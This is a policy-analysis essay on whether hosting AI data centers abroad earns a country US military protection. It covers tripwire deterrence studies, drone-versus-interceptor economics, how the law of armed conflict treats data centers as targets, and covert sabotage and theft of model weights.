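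Reiter and Poast think he overrated small forces, for two reasons. First, deaths don't reliably produce a wider war. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew from both places without a public backlash. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, but President Franklin Roosevelt did not retaliate. Second, an attacker may expect to win before help arrives. Once the attacker holds the territory, the protector has to choose between accepting the loss and fighting a longer, bloodier war to reverse it. A 2016 RAND Corporation war game found that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours.

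They also question the Berlin example. Soviet and East German archives opened since Schelling wrote contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison may have had no attack to deter.

Reiter and Poast's main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949, Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, sought Joseph Stalin's support for an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, and put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused. By September, the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained, a force that American officials called a tripwire. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion, insisting on a quick victory before the Americans could react. Reiter and Poast conclude that the larger force deterred an attack because it could affect the fighting, and that the smaller one failed to because it could only suffer casualties.

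Korea is a useful comparison because the same leaders considered nearly the same attack a year apart, but troop numbers were not the only thing that changed in between. The Soviet Union had also tested its first atomic bomb, and the communists had won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast themselves don't treat the withdrawal as a sufficient cause of the invasion. Deterrence failed in Korea, but the United States sent large forces to its rescue within weeks. The same could happen to a country that hosts data centers, and its people would suffer the war even if its protector eventually won.

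Their third case, Belgium in 1914, is more speculative. Britain had no troops there, and Reiter and Poast argue that a substantial British force would have deterred Germany, whose plan depended on crossing Belgium fast. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the plan, wrote in 1912 that the march would be very difficult if the British army were present. But nobody can know how Germany would have reacted, and Belgium's neutrality made such a deployment politically difficult.

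Other researchers find more value in troops abroad. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) use data since the Second World War and find that American forces on an ally's own soil strengthen deterrence, while a larger share of forces stationed nearby but outside the ally's territory is associated with more deterrence failures. That fits both explanations, since troops in the ally's territory show commitment and can also fight. In the dissertation *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), Slack argues that even small forces can make it harder for the protector to back down by arousing nationalism.

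Survey experiments test whether voters would demand a response. The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward showed 1,200 people, recruited through an Amazon marketplace for small online tasks, five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They varied 15 features at random. Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018) gives their preliminary results:

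| Feature of the scenario | Approximate change in support for intervention |
|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the country, compared with none | +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of US troops, compared with none | +3 points |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | +5 points |
| Even odds of success, compared with near certainty | −6 points |
| Success unlikely, compared with near certainty | −15 points |
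| Several thousand US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | −8 points |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | −17 points |

In these scenarios, the aggressor had not attacked the troops directly. Musgrave and Ward therefore ran two more experiments, described in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), in which the attacker did hit American forces. Support for escalation rose only modestly, and the results fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for reputation. Earlier surveys by other researchers had found stronger reactions, but those surveys used a different question. In one, Michael Tomz found that people who had read that 20 Americans had died disapproved more of a president who threatened to act and then backed down.

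The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took the pair's work, published in *Foreign Policy Analysis* in 2023, to show that tripwires are a misguided policy. That goes further than the pair's 2021 paper, in which they concluded that people should be less confident in tripwires until there is more evidence. Voters are also only one influence on a president, who might fight to protect the country's reputation even if most voters don't care about it.

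The most discouraging figures in the table for a host are those on the odds of winning and the expected casualties, and hosting AI compute improves neither. An air base can make a war easier to win, but a data center needs protection and does little to help defend anything else.

### Damaged servers and dead soldiers

If tripwires work by provoking revenge, machines should make poor ones. The closest evidence concerns drones. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it and said that a pilot would have made "a big, big difference".

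In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested the difference with seven teams of three to five people who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to a fictional country shooting down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, and three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. All three crewed-plane teams recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did.

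Seven teams make a very small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they favored milder retaliation for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived, so pilot deaths alone don't explain the difference.

The comparison with data centers is imperfect. The Predator drone in the game cost about $4 million, and one participant called it "a mostly disposable asset". A 100-megawatt data center is worth about 2,500 times as much. Participants spent more time discussing how to prevent further attacks than expressing anger. Even the drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and one threatened force if there was another attack. A government that lost several data centers could retaliate for the same reason, without any public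 demand for revenge.

Oil facilities are closer to data centers in value. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit two Saudi Aramco processing plants and disrupted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The United States blamed Iran, imposed more sanctions and sent troops and air defenses to Saudi Arabia, but did not bomb Iran. It might have responded more strongly if the plants had been American-owned rather than Saudi-owned, but they mattered more to the world economy than any single data center does now.

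A strike on a data center could kill American technicians. But data centers need few staff for their size, many of those staff may be local or from third countries, and the owner can send Americans home when tension rises. Soldiers serve as a tripwire only because their government keeps them in place when the danger grows. An attacker could also wait until the staff leave, or attack when few people are inside.

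In *Rethinking Reassurance*, written when Poland was asking for a permanent American base, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg argued that drones and ship-based air defenses could reassure allies more than a token force, because a president would be less tempted to withdraw them in a crisis. Former officials from the Baltic states told the researchers they valued having American soldiers at risk but also wanted weapons that could counter Russian air power. The two researchers returned to how military capabilities reassure allies in a later journal article, *Trivial Tripwires?*. Their case for drones and air defenses does not extend to servers, because those weapons reassure allies by being able to shoot, while servers could contribute only by running software for the host's defense, which other servers could also do.

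### How much the protector would lose

The kind of work a data center does affects how much its loss would hurt the protector. A site that answers requests from nearby users mainly serves the host and its neighbors, so its destruction would inconvenience relatively few Americans. Losing a site that trains a leading American model would matter more to Washington, because it could delay a company in the race with China. Brookings groups inference for research with training, since developers use it to build their next models. Ordinary business computing matters less to the U.S. government, however profitable it is. Military work raises the protector's stake most directly, but it also gives an enemy a better reason to attack.

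The models at a site can be worth more than the building. An enemy that captured the site might copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This risk would give Washington a strong interest in keeping the site out of enemy hands, but it could have the owner erase the weights before the enemy arrived, which would prevent the theft without defending the site.

Spare capacity at other sites can reduce the loss to almost nothing. Suppose a company has five equal sites, each 80% busy. It can lose one and fit all its work into the other four. If the sites are 95% busy, the other four can't absorb all the work, and the shortfall equals three-quarters of one site's capacity. A worldwide shortage of chips therefore gives the protector more reason to care about a foreign site, and a surplus gives it less.

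The protector will weigh the burden of defending the site against the harm of losing it. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, an owner that lost a 100-megawatt American site and waited two years for another would lose at most about $15 billion in equipment and revenue. A loss of that size might justify sending air defenses, but a war with a regional power would cost far more and would also take lives. The loss would be roughly ten times larger for a one-gigawatt cluster such as the one planned for Stargate UAE, and losing several such clusters at once could threaten the whole American AI industry. Even then, a protector with spare capacity at home could save much of the value by moving the work there, though the move would have drawbacks.

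The compute owner's option to move models and customers to other countries also weakens deterrence before a war. If the owner starts moving them during a crisis, the attacker can reasonably conclude that the protector has less to fight for, even if the owner is only being prudent. A government can show resolve by ordering its troops to stay, but a company has a duty to its customers to keep their services running.

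### Why the stake could grow

The best argument for hosting is that an ally's calculations about defending the host could change as AI infrastructure spreads. Brookings expects that if the United States came to rely on foreign data centers, host governments could gain influence over American decisions, because moving the work home would be expensive. Its warning about new defense commitments is based on this reasoning.

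But American officials can also act on the warning, by limiting which models companies train abroad or requiring enough capacity at home to replace what is overseas. Brookings' own project is about deciding which work belongs in which countries. If a host tries to become indispensable, Washington may therefore act to prevent it.

Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin made the strongest case for the Gulf shortly before the war, in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. They wrote that data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and that the share could triple by 2028. They argued that slow permits and crowded grids would push AI compute abroad. The Gulf could offer energy, capital, and a base for selling American AI in Africa and Asia, and it would need American chips and software. They called this "asymmetric interdependence" and predicted that it would bind Washington to the Gulf much more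 tightly than official strategy acknowledged.

Their argument depends on American companies needing the Gulf's electricity, but so far the United States' own share of new AI compute has grown. The war also showed that closer ties with Washington could bring danger. Just Security observed in July that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh were dealing with the consequences of a war Washington had led, rather than seeing AI deals bind the United States to the Gulf's defense. A larger American stake in the region would not necessarily make the hosts safer, because Washington could still endanger them.

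Australian writers use a similar word, entanglement, for a different purpose. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, Merchant (2026) wants to make it politically damaging for Washington to cut off Australia's access to the most advanced AI models. She points to a June 2026 directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, after which Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Her plan combines agreements with the American government and AI companies with investment in assets the United States needs, including data centers, minerals and security testing. The plan concerns access to AI, and she doesn't claim that hosting would bring military help. Defending a country in a war could lead to thousands of deaths, so it is a much greater commitment for Washington than maintaining a friendly customer's access.

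Merchant's test for bargaining power is still useful for the military question. An asset gives a country influence if the AI supply chain needs it, nothing else can replace it, and few other countries can supply it. Australia's data centers do not meet the last condition. American cloud companies have announced investments of about $36.2 billion in India, $18.1 billion in Japan and $16.5 billion in Australia, and they are also building in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Merchant thinks hosting the training of leading American models would give Australia more influence, because fewer countries have both the energy and Washington's trust.

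Australia has that trust because it already shares intelligence with the United States, hosts the joint intelligence base at Pine Gap and belongs to AUKUS, a defense pact with the United States and Britain. In Merchant's plan, the security relationship helps attract the AI compute, which makes it hard to learn from existing hosts whether data centers bring protection. If well-protected allies receive most of the sensitive work, hosting and protection will appear together even if hosting adds nothing to it.

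### What Washington has promised

The security arrangements of 2025 give little sign that AI helped Qatar or Saudi Arabia secure US protection. After Iran and then Israel struck Doha that year, Trump signed an executive order on October 1 declaring that the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. The wording is broad enough to cover a data center. But a later president could revoke the order, and Semafor calls the guarantee non-binding. The strategic defense agreement Saudi Arabia signed with Washington in November is also not a Senate-ratified treaty.

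Qatar received such a guarantee and the Emirates did not, although the Emirates had much larger AI plans. This fits Semafor's view that diplomacy mattered more than investment, but the comparison isn't conclusive, since Qatar had just suffered two attacks and hosts the region's largest American base. Diplomacy and investment are harder to separate in the Saudi case, because the Commerce Department approved advanced Nvidia chips for Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, in the same month as the defense agreement. Both governments may have seen the chips and the agreement as parts of one bargain.

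On July 14, 2026, the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into an export category that includes longstanding NATO allies, which let the country buy advanced AI chips without the earlier restrictions. According to Just Security, officials probably wanted to revive stalled AI investments and reward a vocal supporter in the war with Iran. The change does not commit the United States to defend the Emirates. It also removed security conditions that had given Washington some control over the sites, so there may be more chips in the Gulf and less American control over their use.

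Emily Harding went much further in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published soon after the first Iranian strikes. She proposed that Washington announce it would treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, without naming the companies, and respond to the first test with "decisive force". She also suggested that the government share more intelligence with the companies and consider acting as a backup insurer if private policies exclude acts of war. Neither the Qatari order nor the July export rule does what she proposed. Her policy would cover these companies' assets in any country, whereas the Qatari order protects Qatar regardless of who owns the property there.

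Such a declaration would strengthen the middle of the chain, because a president who had made it publicly would find it harder to ignore an attack on a data center, and backup insurance would make the government pay for part of the damage. Leaving the list of companies vague would let Washington avoid a war over a minor site, but an attacker could then hope that its target was not on the list. The policy could also encourage companies to build in dangerous places, because taxpayers and soldiers would carry more of the risk.

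The promise's main weakness for a host is that it would cover the company's property but not the country around it. An enemy could spare the American buildings and bomb the host's ports and power stations. Something like this happened in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, after Kuwait put 11 of its oil tankers under the American flag to get naval protection. In October an Iranian missile hit one of them in Kuwaiti waters and wounded its American captain, and the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in return. Days later another Iranian missile hit Kuwait's own Sea Island oil terminal, and the United States did not retaliate.

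## What makes a data center worth attacking, and when the law allows it

An attacker chooses between a host country's data center and its port based on what it hopes to gain. That gain, B in the attacker's calculation, can come from at least five sources, and a site that offers a lot of one kind of gain may offer almost none of another.

### What an attacker can gain

The most obvious gain from attacking a data center is disrupting military work. Armed forces use data centers to store intelligence, combine sensor data and run AI that helps plan operations. Payroll records can matter too. CSIS describes a strike on March 11, 2026 that disrupted pay for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guard by hitting a Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah, which held their salary data. A small building that runs a targeting system is a more valuable military target than a giant campus serving chatbots, though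 less so if the system is backed up elsewhere. Fast-moving operations also benefit from nearby computing, because delay hampers them. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, therefore think that if any military used the Gulf sites, it was more likely running AI there than storing data.

An attacker can also try to hurt the economy of the owner's country. The direct loss grows with the size of the site, though at Stargate UAE much of it would fall on the Emirates, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists the Emirati company G42 as the likely owner of the chips. The indirect loss comes through share prices. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that technology companies drive the growth of the US stock market, so hitting them also hurts President Trump's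 economic agenda. A site is therefore a more valuable target if its owner is famous and publicly traded.

A third aim is to hurt the host until it presses its protector to stop fighting. The number of local customers matters most for this aim, because one strike harms every organization that relies on the site, as Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College note for the Modern War Institute. The harm is worse when backups fail together. Abuwasel (2026) recounts in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that the March 2026 strikes impaired two of Amazon's three availability zones in the Emirates, which are separate groups of data centers meant to cover for one another. Striking a campus that trains models for users abroad would put little pressure on the host, because local banks would keep working without it. The pressure can also backfire, and the Emirates remained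 a vocal supporter of Washington in the war.

An attacker can frighten investors with less damage. SMEX, a digital rights group, reports that the British operator Pure DC paused all its investments in the region after damage to one of its Emirati facilities. Scaring investors works best against a host country that still needs outside money for a planned flagship campus, and less well once the campus is built and paid for. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) adds that host countries may turn to Chinese firms if attacks on American-linked sites continue. That would benefit China even if it had no part in the attacks.

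Finally, an attacker can send a visible signal by burning a data center, possibly without killing anyone. If the building is nearly empty, the attacker may hope for the same restraint that the officers in Lin-Greenberg's study showed after losing a drone, which would lower the expected punishment, pR. A site far from housing suits this purpose unless hospitals depend on it, because the attack would then still cause deaths.

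Data centers cannot move or hide, which makes all five gains easier to get. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that their owners prepared for hackers and natural disasters but not for military attack. Size helps the defender a little, because one hit is less likely to destroy everything on a large campus.

### A $35,000 drone and a $6 billion site

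Prices seem to favor the attacker heavily. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* puts the cost of a Shahed, the long-range Iranian attack drone that Russia also builds, at $35,000. An advanced Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, according to Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?*.

The price of a large site is less certain. In January 2026 Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, said Stargate UAE would cost more than $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies that figure to the full five-gigawatt campus, but the figure fits the first one-gigawatt cluster better, since Epoch AI now estimates a capital cost of $37.9 billion for one gigawatt. The developer planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, according to Semafor's *Massive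 Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). If cost is spread evenly across the one-gigawatt cluster, those 200 megawatts would cost about $6 billion by the minister's figure and $7.6 billion by Epoch AI's estimate.

| Item | Approximate price | Shahed drones for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| One Shahed drone | $35,000 | 1 |
| One Patriot interceptor | $4 million | 114 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | $6 billion | 171,000 |
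| Stargate UAE, one gigawatt | $30 billion | 857,000 |

The cost of a drone attack includes the drones that never arrive. In Ukraine, about 90% of Shaheds, at $35,000 each, failed to reach their targets, so CSIS calculated that Russia spent roughly $350,000 for each target it struck. If defenders stopped 98%, the cost would be $1.75 million. A drone that does get through carries a 40-kilogram warhead and would normally damage only part of a large site. If it destroyed 1% of the first 200 megawatts, which are worth $6 billion, the damage would be $60 million, or about 34 times what the attacker spent at the 98% interception rate.

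The attacker's costs may be even lower. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) argues that an Iranian-made Shahed costs between $4,000 and $7,000. The lower figure comes from an academic in Tehran and the higher one from comparing Iranian and American tractor prices, so neither is solid. But whether a drone costs $5,000 or $50,000, the price is trivial next to what an attacker could lose in retaliation, so it hardly affects the decision to attack.

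Destroying $60 million of equipment gains the attacker nothing unless the loss weakens an enemy's forces or changes someone's policy. The same drone might have achieved more against a refinery. Comparing the price of a drone with the price of its target shows that an attacker can afford to try, but whether the attack is worthwhile depends on its political effect and the response to it.

Comparing the price of an interceptor with the price of a drone is also misleading, because the defender should compare the interceptor's cost with the damage it prevents. Firing two Patriots at one drone costs $8 million, about 230 times the drone's price. War on the Rocks puts the ratio between roughly 100 to 1 and 230 to 1. But if the two Patriots prevent $60 million in damage, they are well worth their cost.

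Supply is a bigger problem than price. CSIS put American production of the Patriot interceptor at 48 a month, after a large increase, while one Russian factory reportedly makes more than 18,000 Shahed-type drones a year. By April 2026, the United States had fired nearly half its Patriot stockpile in the war with Iran, according to an analysis cited by War on the Rocks. Interceptors used to protect a data center can't protect an air base or a city, so an attacker may gain by drawing fire even if no drone gets through. Cheaper weapons could ease the shortage. Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors* reports that one Ukrainian company can make interceptor drones for as little as $1,400 each.

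### The test in Article 52(2)

Of the five gains, the law of armed conflict recognizes only one, the disruption of military work. The main rule is Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined it, but lawyers regard its definition of a military objective as customary law, which binds them anyway. In the text published by the United Nations, an attacker may target an object only if it meets both of these conditions:

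- By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes "an effective contribution to military action".
- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it, in the circumstances at the time, "offers a definite military advantage".

Every other object is civilian. "Use" refers to what the object does now, and "purpose" to what the enemy intends to do with it. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume under Article 52(3) that it is not.

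Just Security's July 2026 guide, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, says that economic, political and psychological advantages do not meet the second condition, and neither does pressure on the enemy to negotiate. The attacker also has to judge each object separately, so it cannot declare a whole industry or network a target. Iran could not avoid these limits by calling a strike on a Gulf neighbor a reprisal for American violations, because a reprisal may target only the state responsible.

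The United States takes the broader view that objects can be lawful targets if they help sustain a war, including through the money they earn, as oil exports do. Most states and commentators reject this view because it could make almost any business a target. An enemy that adopted it could argue that the profits of American AI companies help pay for American wars, and the United States would be badly placed to object.

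Even when a data center meets both conditions, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Article 57 also requires precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that a foreseeable loss of critical medical services counts as harm if it affects people's health, while trouble reaching a bank account counts only if it eventually has physical consequences, such as severe hunger. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) points out that the effects can spread widely because electricity, healthcare and humanitarian operations all rely on digital systems.

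None of these rules depends on who started the war. A country can lawfully hit a particular building during an illegal attack on the host country, so showing that a data center was a valid target would not justify bringing the host into the war.

### How lawyers disagree about shared servers

Cloud companies often run many customers' work on the same machines. Software may keep military data apart from civilian data, but Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026) note in *In the Line of Fire* that both can still rely on the same physical equipment. A missile strike on that shared equipment would affect both.

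Under the prevailing view, military use of any part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the building's civilian parts then counts in judging proportionality. The Red Cross counts it, but Klonowska and Schmitt report that the United States and Israel do not. The American position therefore gives American companies' shared data centers less protection than the Red Cross's would. Harm to civilians inside or nearby counts under both positions.

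In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), Luke Moffet and Alannah Travers of Queen's University Belfast read the law as protecting data centers much more. They conclude that attacks on data centers are generally prohibited and that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. Even if military AI were running on a shared site, they argue, a physical strike could be indiscriminate because it cannot single out the military servers. They draw on a rule for cyberattacks, where an attacker may be able to disable one server and leave the rest alone. The rule less clearly forbids a missile strike when the attacker has no narrower option, and their argument conflicts with the prevailing view of shared buildings.

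Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, take the broadest view in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), arguing that a data center can qualify as a military objective before any military has used it. A contract for military use of the equipment can be enough to show what the enemy intends, and in some circumstances so can unusually powerful machines. Klonowska and Schmitt disagree that a contract is enough, because they require that the building actually serve the military or be certain to do so. Under the July guide, the mere possibility of conversion to military use is also not enough. Alcala and Nasu's approach is the most dangerous for hosts of AI compute, because AI chips are valuable for being powerful and able to do many kinds of work. However, they add that nobody should presume that a data center is a target.

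Legal experts also disagree about how backups affect the military advantage of destroying data. Alcala and Nasu say that if the same military data is stored in several places, destroying one copy may not give the attacker the advantage the law requires. Klonowska and Schmitt think backups reduce the advantage but don't eliminate it, and that the reduction matters mainly for proportionality. UNIDIR says the attacker should assess the advantage without considering backups. Cloud companies routinely copy data, so good backups might keep a site from being a lawful target on Alcala and Nasu's view, but would make no difference on UNIDIR's.

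The disagreement predates the Gulf strikes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) called the legal status of shared AI infrastructure unclear and asked for treaties or norms to set thresholds. *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) used American airstrike reports and reporting on the ground in Iraq and Syria to study the growing practice of attacking objects that serve both soldiers and civilians. A RUSI analyst said in the *Times Radio Tech Report* (2026) that data centers can be legitimate targets and that the United States had hit some in Iran, which makes it hard for Washington to claim that they are always off limits.

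### The test applied to three kinds of site

An ordinary commercial site that runs banking, shopping and office software is civilian, even if its owner is famous. Under the usual reading, it remains civilian even if the owner has a Pentagon contract for work done elsewhere. Alcala and Nasu's approach makes it easier to argue that the site is a military objective if a contract covers the equipment there. Without such a contract, an attacker would need reliable evidence that a military was going to use the site.

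Whether the law allows an attack on a data center with military customers depends on what they run there. Klonowska and Schmitt say that processing military intelligence would make a data center a target, but that holding personnel records for park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers would not. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept (2026) that a site used solely or mainly for military work is targetable. Microsoft's cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon are in Iowa and Virginia. A foreign host is more likely to have buildings that military and civilian customers share, where an attacker would have to weigh the civilian harm. If the host is in the war, its own armed forces' use of a building can also make it a target. If the military customers leave for good, the building becomes civilian again.

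A site training a commercial model is the hardest case. Amazon's $11 billion data center in Indiana, with 500,000 chips, helped build Anthropic's Claude, which American forces reportedly used in the war with Iran. Having helped build Claude would not make the site a lawful target. Kalpouzos says a site could become one if it is currently training a model that a military uses in its operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects. Klonowska and Schmitt also say the law requires current or planned military use.

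A data center training the next general-purpose model is an intermediate case. Programmers and soldiers may both use the model, and destroying the site would affect military operations only months later. Under the Pentagon's manual, the military advantage need not be immediate, but it must be concrete. The attacker's case would be stronger if a military customer were already waiting for that model. A general expectation that armies will use better AI would be too speculative, and a strike meant only to slow a rival's AI industry would probably fail for the same reason.

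### Did American military use make Gulf data centers targets?

Muhammad Saad puts much of the blame for the attacks on Washington in *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026). He argues that the United States made the Gulf states choose American technology over Chinese to get chips, then used the same commercial cloud infrastructure for its military operations. He cites reports that American forces used Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. The Gulf states' data centers thus became part of a war their governments had not explicitly endorsed.

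The weak point in Saad's argument is that he shows Amazon's services probably helped the American war effort, but not that the Gulf data centers Iran hit did. Amazon has more than 900 data centers in over 50 countries, and there is no public evidence that the military's use of Claude ran in the ones Iran hit. American rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on its bases unless an official authorizes otherwise.

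The Israeli military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until October 2025, when Microsoft cut off the intelligence unit involved. A country can thus end up hosting a foreign army's intelligence without being a party to its war. UNIDIR warns that this could tempt the army's enemy to strike targets in neutral states.

Others reply that attackers choose data centers regardless of what the servers are used for. Dennis Murphy, in The Conversation (2026), suggests that the Gulf sites, which had no air defenses of their own, may have been targets of convenience, "hit because they could be hit". Iranian drones also struck hotels, airports and refineries, so Iran did not need military servers as a reason to attack. Emily Harding of CSIS likewise doubts that Iran or Russia would care about the legal line between companies and combatants.

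Murphy's reply explains Iran's behavior better because it fits the wide range of targets. But military use can still make a data center more likely to be attacked. An attacker that respects the law, or wants other governments to think it does, needs a military reason to strike, and one that mainly wants to disrupt military operations would look for the sites that support them. Iran claimed that the data centers supported enemy forces, which suggests that even a government willing to hit hotels saw some value in having a military reason.

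A host could try to remove that reason by keeping military work out. Such separation would fit with Article 58, which requires states to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks as far as is feasible. South Korea keeps its defense ministry's sensitive files in a separate data center, and when North Korean hackers attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. But Hickey and colleagues say that physical separation is often not feasible for companies that sell the same services to everyone. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute, told The Intercept that even providers may not know what a given data center supports. A host would therefore struggle to enforce a ban, and would find it even harder to convince an enemy that the ban was working. Even a successful ban would leave an attacker the other four gains, and it would remove the work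 most likely to make the United States defend the site.

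## Cyberattack, covert sabotage and preventive attack on AI projects

An enemy can attack a data center by hacking in to disable its cooling, getting an employee to damage its equipment, or dragging a ship's anchor across the cable that connects it to its customers. Strategists call these gray-zone attacks when the attacker can plausibly deny them or keeps them too small to provoke a military response. They are a particular problem for a host country that relies on another country for protection, because the protector can retaliate only against an attacker it can identify.

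### Why retaliation is a weak threat against deniable acts

Identifying who is behind a cyberattack or covert sabotage takes time. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of AI rivalry by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories. In the model, a state can wear down a rival's computing power through hacking, attacks on cooling and power controls, and supply disruption, which all leave less evidence of who acted than a bombing does. Participants in RAND's crisis exercise *Infinite Potential* played senior American officials advising the president after a global cyberattack. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

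Companies can cause further delay. The American Security Project notes that US data center operators have no general duty to report break-ins by outsiders, so the authorities rarely hear of them. At a hosted site, the evidence belongs to a foreign company that may fear losing customers if it admits a breach.

A protector may not use force even if it knows who carried out the attack. Governments live with constant hacking, and a day's outage at a data center looks more like a commercial problem than an act of war. Rough (2025) argues in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* that the United States has no clear thresholds separating routine intrusions into cloud infrastructure from attacks that would justify a military response. An attacker can exploit this by causing many small failures instead of one large one.

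It is also unclear who should respond to an attack. If someone sabotages an American company's servers abroad, the host country has jurisdiction over the crime, but the company bears the loss. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines the US government's security obligations toward privately owned, American-linked AI sites in other countries. A host that trades heavily with the suspected attacker may prefer not to accuse it, and Washington would find it awkward to retaliate for an incident that the host calls an accident.

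All of this lowers p, the chance of retaliation in the attacker's calculation. Suppose a protector would retaliate half the time for an attack that it could trace and considered serious. An open missile strike meets both conditions, so p is 0.5. For sabotage, suppose the protector has a 50% chance of identifying the attacker and, if it does, a 40% chance of considering the damage serious. Then p is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1.

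With the invented figures used earlier, an attacker loses 2 by carrying out a strike and another 30 if it suffers retaliation. An open strike has an expected loss of 2 + 15 = 17, which exceeds the gain of 16, so the protector deters it. Sabotage has an expected loss of 2 + 3 = 5, so the same protector doesn't deter an attacker that gains 6 from it. If sabotage became harder, so that the attacker lost more than 3 by carrying it out, it would no longer be worthwhile either.

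Secrecy has drawbacks for the attacker too. An unexplained outage frightens investors less than a burning building does, and an attacker that wants the host to change its policy has to let the host know who was responsible. Deniable attacks therefore suit a state that wants to weaken a rival or steal from it more than one that wants to pressure it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that American policy aim to make hostile acts against US AI assets rarer and less severe rather than to deter all of them.

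### What spies and saboteurs have done so far

Model weights are files, so a thief can copy them without disrupting the system, and the owner may never notice. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, judged in April 2025 that China could very likely steal a leading model if it wanted to. State hackers can take large amounts of data from a guarded site. In a breach that Rough dates to 2016, North Korean hackers took about 235 gigabytes of classified military files from South Korea's defense data center. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, would take up only about four times as much space.

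A host's own government could also gain access to the data. Brookings points out that even close allies may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes better-protected, purpose-built facilities with strict internal partitions and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. It says companies could build them with existing technology.

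Theft may even protect a site from attack, because an enemy that is copying models from it would lose that access by destroying it. That potential loss gives the enemy a D of its own in the calculation. The owner would still be losing its models, however, and the protection would end once the thief had what it wanted.

Hackers can also break into a system, do no damage and keep the access for a crisis. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. Their aim was to disrupt critical services in a conflict over Taiwan. According to the American Security Project, the FBI identified about 200 organizations that the group had compromised. The hackers spent ten months inside the network of a small Massachusetts utility that supplies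 electricity and drinking water.

CISA's finding concerned utilities and transport, not AI data centers, but data centers depend on the same kinds of power and water systems. Deterrence barely applies while the hackers are only waiting, because there is no damage to retaliate for. When they act, a war may already have begun, and one more act of sabotage would add little to the punishment they expect.

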